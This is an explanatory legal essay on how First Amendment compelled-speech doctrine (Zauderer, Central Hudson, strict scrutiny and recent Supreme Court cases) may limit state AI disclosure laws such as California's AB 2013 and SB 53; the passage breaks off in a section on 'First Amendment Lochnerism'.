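# Compelled-speech doctrine and the future of disclosure-based AI regulation in the United States

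## Compelled disclosure and the three tests courts apply

Compelled speech is speech that the government orders a person or company to make. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits such orders, and the court rulings on those limits are known as the compelled-speech doctrine. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in cases about schoolchildren and motorists. Businesses now use it to challenge disclosure mandates, which are laws that require a company to publish information or report it to a regulator. American AI regulation consists largely of disclosure mandates, so the doctrine may limit how much the law can make AI developers reveal.

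California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to publish a safety framework (their plan for managing severe risks), disclose how they assessed and reduced those risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) also describes a bipartisan House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set national training-data rules. Unlike the size of a dataset, which is a measured fact, a risk assessment contains the developer's own judgment of how dangerous its product is, and that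 difference matters a great deal in court.

### How an order to publish became a speech question

The doctrine's founding case was about schoolchildren rather than businesses. In January 1942 the West Virginia Board of Education ordered every pupil to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Jehovah's Witnesses regard the flag as an image that the Book of Exodus forbids them to serve, and their children refused. Schools expelled the children, and the state could prosecute their parents, who faced fines of up to $50 and up to thirty days in jail. Six Supreme Court justices sided with the families in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion". He also thought that government needs more urgent grounds to force someone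 to speak than to silence them.

*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) applied the same principle to license plates. New Hampshire put the motto "Live Free or Die" on the plates of passenger cars and made it a misdemeanor to cover the words. George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, objected on religious and political grounds and taped over them. The state charged him three times in five weeks, and he went to jail for 15 days when he refused to pay his fines. The Supreme Court ruled for him, with Chief Justice Warren Burger writing that freedom of thought includes "the right to refrain from speaking at all" and that New Hampshire had turned the Maynards' car into a billboard for its ideology.

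Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that speech is not compelled unless the speaker makes a real or apparent assertion, and that nobody who sees a state-issued license plate thinks the driver is endorsing the motto. A company that posts a safety report under its own name, on its own website, does make an assertion, so many AI mandates would probably count as compelled speech even under Rehnquist's narrower account.

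Neither case explains why a corporation should have the same right. Employers had tried the argument early. According to *The Law of Compelled Speech*, an article in the Texas Law Review, the first state statute that any court struck down on free speech grounds was a Georgia law, struck down in 1894, that required employers to give dismissed workers a letter explaining the dismissal. But in *Barnette*, Jackson contrasted speech with business regulation. He wrote that, so far as due process is concerned, a state may regulate a public utility on any rational basis but may not restrict speech on such slender grounds.

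Forty-three years later, a public utility invoked the stricter rule and won. Pacific Gas and Electric had for decades put a newsletter in its monthly billing envelope, and California's utilities commission ordered it to give a consumer group called TURN space in the same envelope. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court vacated the order. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that corporations, like individuals, choose what not to say when they choose to speak, and that the order might push the company into answering views it disliked. Only three other justices joined his opinion. Justice Thurgood Marshall supplied the fifth vote but agreed only with the result. A law review comment, *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission of California*, described the decision as breaking new ground.

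The utility objected to carrying someone else's opinions, but AI laws mostly require companies to disclose facts about themselves. Two further cases address compelled statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what percentage of past collections had actually reached charity. The Court reasoned that forcing someone to say what he would otherwise leave out "necessarily alters the content of the speech" (quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy). *Hurley v. Irish–American Gay Group of Boston* (1995), a dispute over who could march in a parade, confirmed that the right against compelled speech covers facts a speaker would rather not state, as well as opinions. It also noted an exception for factual, uncontroversial information in commercial advertising.

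Most business cases involve that exception. There is also an older and broader way around the doctrine. Justice Frank Murphy, concurring in *Barnette*, accepted that essential operations of government may require people to speak, as when a court compels testimony. A Congressional Research Service report, *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, adds that a law regulating conduct rather than speech needs only a rational basis, though the line is hard to draw and the Supreme Court has not often relied on it to uphold a law. Lawyers use the term "First Amendment coverage" for the threshold question of whether an activity raises a free speech issue at all, as distinct from whether the speaker wins.

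### Strict scrutiny, *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*

When a disclosure mandate raises a free speech question, courts apply one of three tests. Strict scrutiny is the default for content-based laws, which single out speech by what it says. A requirement to state something specific usually counts as content-based. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

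New Hampshire failed to justify requiring its motto on passenger license plates. The state argued that the motto helped police identify passenger cars, but the Supreme Court found that the plates' distinctive pattern of letters and numbers already offered a less intrusive way to do so. The state also wanted to promote history, state pride and individualism, but the Court held that an interest in spreading an ideology cannot outweigh a person's right not to carry the message. A state defending a frontier AI law would have a weightier interest, public safety, but would probably have the most trouble with tailoring.

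The middle test comes from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of December 1973, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. In 1977, after the shortage had ended, it kept the ban to conserve energy. Central Hudson sued, and Justice Powell's majority opinion set out a four-part analysis for commercial speech, which it said the Constitution protects less than other speech. Powell reasoned that advertisers know their products well enough to check their own claims, and that their profit motive makes regulation less likely to silence them.

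A court first asks whether the speech is misleading or concerns unlawful activity. If it does either, the First Amendment does not protect it. Otherwise, the government must have a substantial interest, and the regulation must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Nobody claimed that the advertising New York banned was false. Conservation was plainly a substantial interest, and the ban advanced it, since the company would hardly have contested the ban unless advertising increased electricity sales. A second interest, in fair rates, did not justify the ban because its link to advertising was too speculative. The Court struck down the ban because it was more extensive than necessary. It covered even advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might save energy, and New York had not shown that a milder rule would fail. Powell suggested that the regulator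 might instead require advertisements to include information about a service's efficiency and cost.

Five years later the Court said how it would review a rule of roughly that kind. Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, placed an advertisement in 36 newspapers offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. It read: "If there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients." He received more than 200 inquiries and filed suits for 106 women. The advertisement did not mention that clients who lost might still owe litigation costs, which are separate from legal fees. Ohio publicly reprimanded him for that omission, for using a drawing of the device, and for soliciting clients with legal advice.

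In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, the Supreme Court (1985) threw out the reprimand so far as it rested on the drawing and the advice, because there the state had suppressed truthful speech. It upheld the reprimand for the missing line about costs, with six of the eight participating justices joining that part of the opinion. Justice Byron White reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in keeping a particular fact from them. Ohio had required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of the service. Such a requirement stands if it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

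A footnote made the test even easier for the government to meet. A challenger cannot defeat a disclosure rule merely by imagining a less restrictive alternative or by showing that the rule addresses only part of a problem. Ohio also did not need a survey to prove that readers confuse fees with costs, because the Court found the risk of confusion self-evident.

### Which test applies

Which test a court uses, and often who wins, usually depends on whether the compelled speech is commercial and, if it is, whether the lenient *Zauderer* test or the stricter *Central Hudson* test governs.

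The Supreme Court has never settled on a definition of commercial speech. *Central Hudson* contains two: "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience", and speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the first would cover an economist's treatise on the money supply or a union leader's call to strike. He was less troubled by the second, though he thought it might be somewhat too narrow. A training-data summary on a developer's website doesn't propose a sale, so it fits the narrower definition poorly. Whether it fits the broader one depends on whether its audience is taken to be customers choosing a model or journalists, artists and legislators. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts often consider whether the speech promotes a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, but that courts disagree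 about how far the category extends beyond advertising.

Developers can argue that speech about AI is more than commercial because AI is a matter of public debate. The *Central Hudson* majority rejected a similar argument from Justice Stevens, who wanted full protection for advertisements that touch on politically debated issues. The majority reasoned that most products connect to some public concern, so nearly any seller could then claim the highest protection. But the majority was addressing statements made in the course of selling something, and it is less clear that its reasoning applies to a report that a company writes only because a statute requires it.

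If the speech is commercial, the government will want the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, under which it must show that the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial. The "uncontroversial" requirement has become more important since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court declined to apply *Zauderer* to a notice about abortion. In *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, a guide for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Branum (2025) applies the tests to AI disclosures. She places under *Zauderer* a notice that a subscription chatbot's answers come from AI and may contain errors. A required statement in the terms of service about existential risk to humanity might fail as neither factual nor uncontroversial. An order to reveal how a developer trains its model to avoid hate speech could draw strict scrutiny because, in her view, it burdens editorial choices that the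 First Amendment fully protects.

### Whether *Zauderer* reaches beyond deception

The Supreme Court tied its holding to "the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers". Lawyers have argued ever since over whether those words limit the test to disclosures that prevent deception or only describe the case the Court was deciding.

Most courts that have faced the question take the broad view. They apply *Zauderer* to compelled commercial disclosure generally, even when there is no misleading advertisement to correct, and *Central Hudson* to restrictions on commercial speech. The full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., adopted this view in 2014, when it upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. Sokhansanj and Arnold list other rules that courts have reviewed under *Zauderer*, including warnings about cigarettes, sugar and cell phone radiation and a federal rule on share buybacks.

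Businesses that challenge disclosure laws, and some judges, hold that the *Zauderer* test covers only the correction of misleading commercial speech, because the Supreme Court has never used it to uphold a disclosure requirement in any other context. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2010 that he would be willing to reexamine *Zauderer*. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the restrictive reading a minority position. Still, the federal judge who declined in March 2026 to block AB 2013 used *Central Hudson*, partly because he saw training data as far removed from the setting of *Zauderer*.

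Other courts treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, so a disclosure requirement that falls outside the exception may still pass *Central Hudson*'s stricter test. Some apply the stricter test first and, if the law survives, do not decide whether *Zauderer* applies.

Goldman (2023) argues in *Zauderer and Compelled Editorial Transparency* that the relaxed test does not cover laws that make internet services explain their editorial decisions about other people's posts, whatever the state's purpose. His argument applies to AI only to the extent that training and filtering a model count as editing, which is contested.

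The wording of the holding supports the sceptics, but the reasoning favours the broad view, because White's account of why an advertiser has little to lose by stating a fact does not depend on anyone having been deceived. *Central Hudson* also offers the broad view some support. The disclosures Powell suggested there were meant to save energy, not prevent fraud, although he never said what test they would face. The dispute matters for AI because few AI mandates respond to a misleading advertisement, so on the restrictive reading nearly all of them would have to survive at least the *Central Hudson* test.

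### One invented rule under each test

Suppose a state requires every developer that sells access to a language model to publish the exact number of tokens (word fragments) in its training set. The state says it wants buyers to be able to compare products. AB 2013 is less strict, since it accepts ranges and estimates.

If the court decides that the posting is not commercial speech and applies strict scrutiny, the rule almost certainly falls. Comparison shopping is a respectable goal, but a judge is unlikely to call it compelling. The state might argue instead that the rule serves safety, because more data makes models more capable and more hazardous. It would then have to explain why the public needs the figure, when a confidential filing would inform the officials who could act on it. *Riley* weakens the state's case here as well, because the Court observed that North Carolina could publish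 the fundraisers' figures itself without making them recite the numbers to donors.

Under *Central Hudson*, the case becomes a dispute over evidence. The state has a substantial interest in informing buyers, but it would have to show that the size of the dataset informs them. The developer will argue that a smaller, cleaner dataset can yield a better model, so the raw count lends only "ineffective or remote support" to the state's purpose. The state would want testimony from customers who use such figures. On tailoring, the developer will ask why a range would not be enough, and what buyers gain from an exact figure that outweighs what competitors gain. The case could go either way, and a state that required only a range would be much safer.

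Under *Zauderer*, the rule probably stands. A token count is a fact, even if engineers might disagree about whether to include duplicates or machine-written text. The argument about ranges loses most of its force because a challenger cannot win just by pointing to a less restrictive alternative. The burden is slight for a company that already knows the number, so the developer's best remaining claim is that publication gives away a trade secret. A judge who limits *Zauderer* to preventing deception would also look at the developer's advertising. If the developer advertises the largest training set in the industry, the count confirms or corrects that claim, and the judge would apply *Zauderer*'s more lenient test. If its advertising never mentions data, the judge would apply *Central Hudson* instead.

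If the state also required the developer to declare whether the dataset is large enough to make the model dangerous, it would be compelling a risk characterization, which is a judgment about how dangerous a product is. A court would struggle to call that purely factual.

### How these disputes reach a ruling

Companies challenging a disclosure law usually ask at the start for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the lawsuit proceeds. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair, how the hardships balance, and where the public interest lies. Because the Supreme Court treats even a short loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm, the decision usually depends on the likelihood of winning. The judge has to predict the outcome from a limited record, which makes it awkward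 to apply a test like *Central Hudson* that depends heavily on evidence.

The outcome also depends on how much of a law the company challenges. Zauderer contested his reprimand, so he challenged the law as Ohio applied it to him. In a facial challenge, a company asks the court to strike down a provision for everyone. In free speech cases, it must show that the provision's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this rule in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state social media laws. A developer might show that one item in a long disclosure statute is unconstitutional as applied to its business and still lose a facial challenge to the whole statute.

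Appeals from federal trial courts go to regional courts called circuits, and a circuit's decision binds only the trial courts in its region. A disagreement between circuits, called a circuit split, can last for years unless the Supreme Court takes a case to resolve it. California is in the Ninth Circuit, New York in the Second and Illinois in the Seventh. Challenges to the three states' frontier AI laws would therefore go to three different appeals courts, which could reach opposite results on nearly identical reporting duties.

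## How the Supreme Court widened speech protection for business, 2011 to 2026

The Supreme Court could settle such disagreements, but since 2010 it has seldom ruled on a law that makes an ordinary company state facts about itself. It has widened speech rights mainly in cases about drug marketing, abortion, union fees and charity donors, and lawyers for business have applied that reasoning to disclosure mandates. In 2010 the Court still generally accepted compelled disclosure.

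### The position in 2010

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), five justices held that corporations may spend without limit on independent political advocacy, and eight, all but Clarence Thomas, upheld disclosure rules. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it on television. Federal law required such advertisements to identify who was responsible for them. Anyone who spent more than $10,000 a year on election-season broadcasts also had to file a report naming the spender and some contributors. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that these rules may burden speech but do not stop anyone from speaking, and that they help voters judge who is addressing them. He applied "exacting scrutiny", which at the time required a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest.

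Two months later, the Court decided *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). A Minnesota law firm challenged a federal rule that required firms advertising help with debts to call themselves a "debt relief agency" and mention that they help people file for bankruptcy. The firm thought the label would confuse clients. No justice voted to strike down the requirement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor applied *Zauderer* because advertisements that promise relief from debt without mentioning bankruptcy are inherently misleading, and she noted that the firm could still add that its staff were lawyers. The Court therefore treated a term coined by Congress as factual, which helps a state whose AI law uses labels the state invented.

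### Prescription records and the sale of information

The shift began with a law that restricted speech. Pharmacies keep records of which doctor prescribed which drug, and many sold them to data-mining firms, which leased reports on doctors' prescribing habits to drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' sales representatives used the reports to decide which doctors to visit and how to pitch expensive brand-name drugs, a practice the industry calls detailing. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies and insurers from selling these records, or letting anyone use them for marketing, without the doctor's consent. It also barred manufacturers from using them for marketing. Data miners and an association of brand-name manufacturers sued.

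In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), six Supreme Court justices voted to strike down Vermont's restriction on using prescription records to market drugs. Justice Kennedy wrote that the law burdened speech with a particular content, marketing, by particular speakers, sales representatives. Researchers and insurers could still use the same records, and Vermont had funded its own program to educate doctors about cheaper drugs. The legislature had found that the goals of drug marketing often conflict with the state's goals and that the market for ideas about medicines was one-sided. Kennedy took these findings as proof that Vermont was singling out sales representatives, and he wrote that a state may not burden speech to tilt a debate its own way.

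Vermont argued that selling data is conduct and that the records are a commodity. Kennedy answered that creating and disseminating information is speech. He saw no need to decide whether the records were an exception, because the law would call for "heightened" scrutiny even if they were a commodity. He then found that the law failed that scrutiny. Vermont claimed to protect doctors' privacy, yet it let pharmacies share the records with almost anyone who was not selling drugs. It also wanted to cut medical costs, but tried to do so by making truthful sales pitches less persuasive. Kennedy did not say whether heightened scrutiny is stricter than *Central Hudson*, because he thought the law failed under either test.

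Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, regarded the law as ordinary economic regulation that did not call for heightened scrutiny. According to the law firm Hangley Aronchick (2016), he accused the majority of returning to the era of *Lochner v. New York*.

*Sorrell* did not decide a compelled-speech question. Vermont's original statute had also required sales representatives to tell doctors about alternative treatments, but the legislature repealed that duty before the case reached the Court. The decision still matters to disclosure mandates because, if prescription records are speech, a summary of an AI developer's training data almost certainly is too. A state will therefore struggle to argue that its mandate raises no First Amendment question. Developers can also object that a law singles out their industry, and look for hostility in its legislative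 findings. A threshold based on computing power or revenue looks more neutral than Vermont's list, but it still singles out a handful of speakers.

### Notices at pregnancy centers

In 2018 the Court ruled on compelled notices. California had passed a law aimed at crisis pregnancy centers, which offer free pregnancy services and try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state provided free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a number to call. Centers without a license had to say so on site and in all their advertising, using 48-point type at the entrance. In Los Angeles County the notices had to appear in 13 languages. Two centers and an association sued, and two lower courts refused to block the law.

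In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), five justices reversed a Ninth Circuit decision that had applied a relaxed test for "professional speech" and upheld the notice required of licensed clinics. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, refused to recognize such a category, partly because a state could then reduce people's speech rights simply by requiring them to hold a license.

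Thomas discussed *Zauderer* in one paragraph. He wrote that the licensed notice had nothing to do with the clinics' own services, since it advertised the state's, and that the state's services included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Nobody disputed that California offered the programs in its notice, so Thomas was applying the word to the subject of the statement rather than its accuracy. Ohio's rule about legal costs had been uncontroversial in both senses. Lawyers could now argue that an accurate disclosure was controversial because of its subject. Breyer objected in dissent that people argue about the morality of abortion, not about whether a state program exists.

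The opinion is better read narrowly, as objecting that California forced clinics to promote someone else's services, including abortion, which the clinics existed to oppose. Thomas introduced the mismatch with the clinics' own services as the most obvious defect, and he mentioned abortion as one of the services in the notice. On this reading, a developer required to report its own test results would have a much weaker objection, because it is describing its own product. On a broader reading, a true statement loses the benefit of *Zauderer* whenever it touches a political dispute, and few statements about advanced AI would qualify.

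After setting *Zauderer* aside, Thomas did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the licensed notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. California had nearly 1,000 community clinics serving more than 5.6 million patients a year, and it had exempted most of them from a notice supposedly meant to inform low-income women. The state could also have run its own publicity campaign.

The Court rejected the notice for unlicensed centers on different grounds. Thomas assumed that *Zauderer* applied and held that California would probably lose anyway, because the state had to prove that the notice addressed a real harm and did not unduly burden speech. Howe's *Divided court rules for anti-abortion pregnancy centers in challenge to California law* traces the statute to a concern that the centers were passing themselves off as full-service clinics. But at oral argument, California's lawyer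 denied that the law rested on women failing to realize what the centers were, which left the state without evidence of a problem. The notice was also burdensome, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

This half of the decision gets less attention than the line about abortion, but it may prove just as important for AI laws. In 1985 Ohio needed no survey to show that clients confuse fees with costs, but after *NIFLA* a state that relies on the most lenient test should expect to need evidence of the harm its disclosure prevents. Thomas added that California could still gather such evidence later in the case.

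Thomas also left open whether *Zauderer* covers only deception. The majority said it need not decide what kind of state interest would justify a notice like the one for unlicensed centers. He added that the majority did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Breyer, joined by Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan, thought so general an assurance would increase litigation. The assurance presumably protects the warnings on cigarette packets. No warning about advanced AI has been around for long, so to be covered, an AI mandate would have to qualify as a factual product disclosure, which again raises the question of what "uncontroversial" means.

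### Five decisions outside ordinary product disclosure

Thomas took his starting point in *NIFLA*, that content-based laws are presumptively unconstitutional, from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, let political and ideological signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to events, and a small church that met in borrowed buildings objected. All nine justices ruled for the church. Thomas, writing for six of them, held that a law that on its face treats speech differently according to its subject faces strict scrutiny, even if its purpose is innocent. Breyer agreed with the result but warned that securities rules, drug labels and airline safety briefings all depend on content. Taken literally, *Reed* covers every disclosure mandate, since each one dictates the subject of speech. The Court has not taken it that far, because it still applies separate tests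 to commercial speech.

*Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), decided the day after *NIFLA*, concerned union fees. Mark Janus, a child support specialist employed by Illinois, had refused to join the union that bargained for him, but state law made him pay it about $45 a month. Five justices held that such fees violate the First Amendment and overruled a 1977 precedent. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that compelling people to speak does a harm that silencing them does not, because it coerces them into betraying their convictions. He did not choose between exacting and strict scrutiny because the fees failed both. Kagan, in dissent, accused the majority of "weaponizing the First Amendment". The holding protects public employees and gives companies no new right, but opponents of disclosure laws now use Alito's explanation of why compelled speech is so harmful.

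*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the decision that deals most directly with a reporting duty. California required charities that raised money in the state to give the attorney general a list of their largest donors, which they already sent to the IRS. The filings were supposed to be confidential, but the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. Six justices struck down the requirement for all charities, not only the two that sued. They held that such a requirement must be narrowly tailored to the government's interest, a stricter form of exacting scrutiny than the one in *Citizens United*. California's requirement failed because the state collected tens of thousands of donor lists and almost never used them to start an investigation. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the state could instead subpoena a charity it suspected. Sotomayor, joined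 by Breyer and Kagan, wrote that the ruling put a "bullseye" on reporting and disclosure requirements.

*Bonta* suggests that a confidential filing is not always a legally safe alternative to publication. A state that collected safety reports and left them unread would be open to the same criticism as California. But the case concerned freedom of association, which protects donors who might face threats or harassment if others learned their names, and an AI company's incident report does not reveal its supporters.

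In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), Lorie Smith, a Colorado website designer, wanted to sell wedding websites but would not make them for same-sex couples. She sued before the state had taken any action against her, and Colorado agreed that the sites would be her own original expression. Six justices held that the state could not use its antidiscrimination law to make her create them. Sotomayor's dissent, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, treated the refusal as conduct, the denial of a service to a class of customers. The decision confirmed that people who sell expression keep full First Amendment protection. The case did not involve factual disclosure, and the ruling depended heavily on what the two sides had agreed about the websites.

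*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) involved duties closer to those that AI laws impose. Florida and Texas had limited large social media platforms' power to remove or demote posts, and had required them to explain individual decisions to affected users. All nine justices voted to send both cases back, without a final ruling on whether the laws were constitutional, because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. Writing for the majority, Kagan added that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. On the duty to explain, she told the lower courts to ask whether the disclosures unduly burden expression, and she cited *Zauderer*. The citation suggests that the lenient test from that case, which concerned a lawyer's advertisement, can also apply to a company's account of its own editorial choices.

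Alito, joined by Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch, also thought the *Zauderer* test applied to the explanation duties. Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*. The justices had declined to review the two laws' broader transparency rules, such as duties to publish moderation policies and periodic reports, so *Moody* did not address the provisions that most resemble a frontier AI law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was unsure whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful.

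### The two decisions of spring 2026

Roberts had suggested subpoenas as the milder alternative to mass reporting. Five years later the Court heard a challenge to a subpoena that New Jersey's attorney general had issued in 2023 to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers in the state. According to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026), the state wanted donors' names, addresses, telephone numbers and employers so it could ask a sample of them whether they had been misled into thinking the centers provided abortions.

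On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice in an opinion by Justice Gorsuch. It held that the subpoena had already injured the organization's right of association (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). That injury gave First Choice standing, the concrete stake a party needs before a federal court will hear its case. First Choice could therefore sue without waiting for a state court to order compliance (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026).

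Whether the subpoena is lawful remains undecided. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) reported that the justices had found a likely First Amendment violation, which goes further than a holding about standing. Even Americans United for Life's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), which celebrated the result, described the question as narrow and procedural. The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment (2026) reversed the Third Circuit and sent the case back. For companies, the ruling's value is in when they can sue. A developer that receives a state demand for records may try to go straight to federal court, but it would first have to show that the demand injures speech or association, not merely that answering it would cost money.

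A month earlier, on March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, offers only talk therapy. A 2019 state law forbade licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and to assist a client undergoing gender transition. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and upheld it because it had a rational basis, but eight justices voted to reverse.

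Gorsuch held that the law, as applied to Chiles's conversations, regulated speech by viewpoint: it allowed one side of an argument and forbade the other. The lower courts had therefore used too weak a test. Chiles did not challenge the ban on physical treatments, and the Court sent the case back without striking down the statute.

*Chiles* concerned a Colorado restriction on speech, so it does not decide what a government may compel anyone to say. It will still come up in disclosure cases, and both sides can use it. Gorsuch wrote that the First Amendment "is no word game" and that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment. By the same logic, a legislature gains little by labeling a duty to publish a risk assessment as product safety regulation. Colorado had also cited older laws on licensing, informed consent and malpractice, but Gorsuch refused to combine separate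 traditions into a new, broader category of less protected speech. A state that defends AI reporting by citing the general history of safety regulation would meet the same objection.

States can quote a different passage, in which Gorsuch acknowledged that courts generally use less searching review for laws that require only "factual, noncontroversial information" in commercial speech. He wrote that such laws, like those against fraud and defamation, have a long historical tradition, and he did not limit them to preventing deception. Critics of *Zauderer* would describe the decision less favorably. However, the passage summarized existing law in a case about something else, so a lower court need not treat it as settling the dispute over deception.

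Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, agreed with the result but thought a law that regulates a subject without favoring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. In her view, the Court reserves its toughest test for laws that carry a realistic risk of suppressing ideas. A reporting duty that applies to every large developer, whatever its opinions about AI, fits her description of a neutral law quite well, although only two justices signed the opinion. Jackson, the sole dissenter, argued that states may regulate medical treatment even when the treatment is talk, and quoted Breyer's complaint in *NIFLA* about medical professionals using the Constitution "as a weapon".

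### Cases that went the government's way

The Court's recent record is mixed. Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* cites *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Court upheld a content-based limit on trademarks without applying strict scrutiny. The Court had already narrowed *Reed* in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Five justices held that a sign rule does not face strict scrutiny merely because it treats signs advertising something elsewhere differently from signs for the premises where they stand, even though an official has to read a sign to tell which kind it is.

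In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld, without dissent, a law that barred TikTok from the United States on national security grounds unless its Chinese parent company sold the app, which had about 170 million American users. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that do not depend on content. This test resembles *Central Hudson*, but it asks whether a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found the interest in keeping China from collecting Americans' data sufficient. TikTok had proposed disclosure requirements as one of several milder alternatives, but the Court said Congress did not have to choose the mildest. The Court also deferred to the government's predictions about a danger that had not fully materialized. A state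 defending a law on catastrophic AI risk would ask for the same deference, but its claim would be weaker because states do not run foreign policy and a duty to publish particular statements is harder to describe as independent of content.

Five months later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), six justices upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check that visitors are adults. The Fifth Circuit had applied only rational-basis review, although adults have a right to see the material. Thomas, who also wrote *NIFLA*, chose intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state may keep minors away from such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Kagan, dissenting with Sotomayor and Jackson, wanted strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by content, although these three are usually the justices most sceptical of speech claims by business. The statute had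 also ordered the websites to display warnings that pornography is addictive and harms the brain. The Fifth Circuit blocked those warnings as compelled speech, and Texas did not ask the Supreme Court to revive them, so the justices did not consider whether a state can compel such statements about risk.

### Holdings on business disclosure and what lower courts infer

None of the decisions from *Sorrell* to *First Choice* struck down a law that required a for-profit company to state facts about its own product. The disclosure mandates that the Court blocked in those years applied to pregnancy centers (*NIFLA*) and charities (*Bonta*), most of them nonprofits that promote a cause. *Zauderer* and *Milavetz* remain good law. Both concerned misleading advertisements, so most lower courts rely on an inference when they apply *Zauderer* to disclosures with other purposes.

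Lower courts have also disagreed about what "uncontroversial" means. Some have asked whether the subject is politically disputed, while others have asked whether the required statement takes a side. The Supreme Court has not endorsed either approach. It also has not decided whether a report required by statute counts as commercial speech if it never appears in an advertisement.

Lawyers who challenge AI reporting duties must either extend *Bonta*'s tailoring rule from donors' names to a company's technical records, or argue from *303 Creative* and *Moody* that building a model is expression, so questions about how it was built intrude on editorial choices. Both arguments are plausible enough to put before a trial judge, but neither follows directly from any Supreme Court decision.

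## The charge of First Amendment Lochnerism and the counts of who wins

Critics of these decisions accuse the Court of First Amendment Lochnerism, or using free speech to strike down economic regulation as courts once used liberty of contract in the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905). Scholars have also tried to count who wins speech cases. The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because neither of the main studies separates disclosure mandates from other laws.

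### Bakers' hours and liberty of contract

In 1895 New York limited bakery employees to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. A court fined Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner in Utica, $50 for letting an employee work longer. He appealed to the Supreme Court, and five justices sided with him. Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the majority that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away liberty without due process of law, protects the freedom of employers and workers to agree on hours. He did not think baking was unhealthy enough to justify the limit, and he suspected that health was a pretext for regulating labor. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a book by an English philosopher who opposed most state regulation.

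*Business Licensing and Constitutional Liberty*, a Yale Law Journal article, dates the *Lochner* era from the end of the Gilded Age through much of the Great Depression, when the doctrine obstructed the New Deal. The labor law blog OnLabor puts the end in 1937, when the Court upheld a minimum wage in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. Since then, courts have normally upheld economic regulations that have a rational basis.

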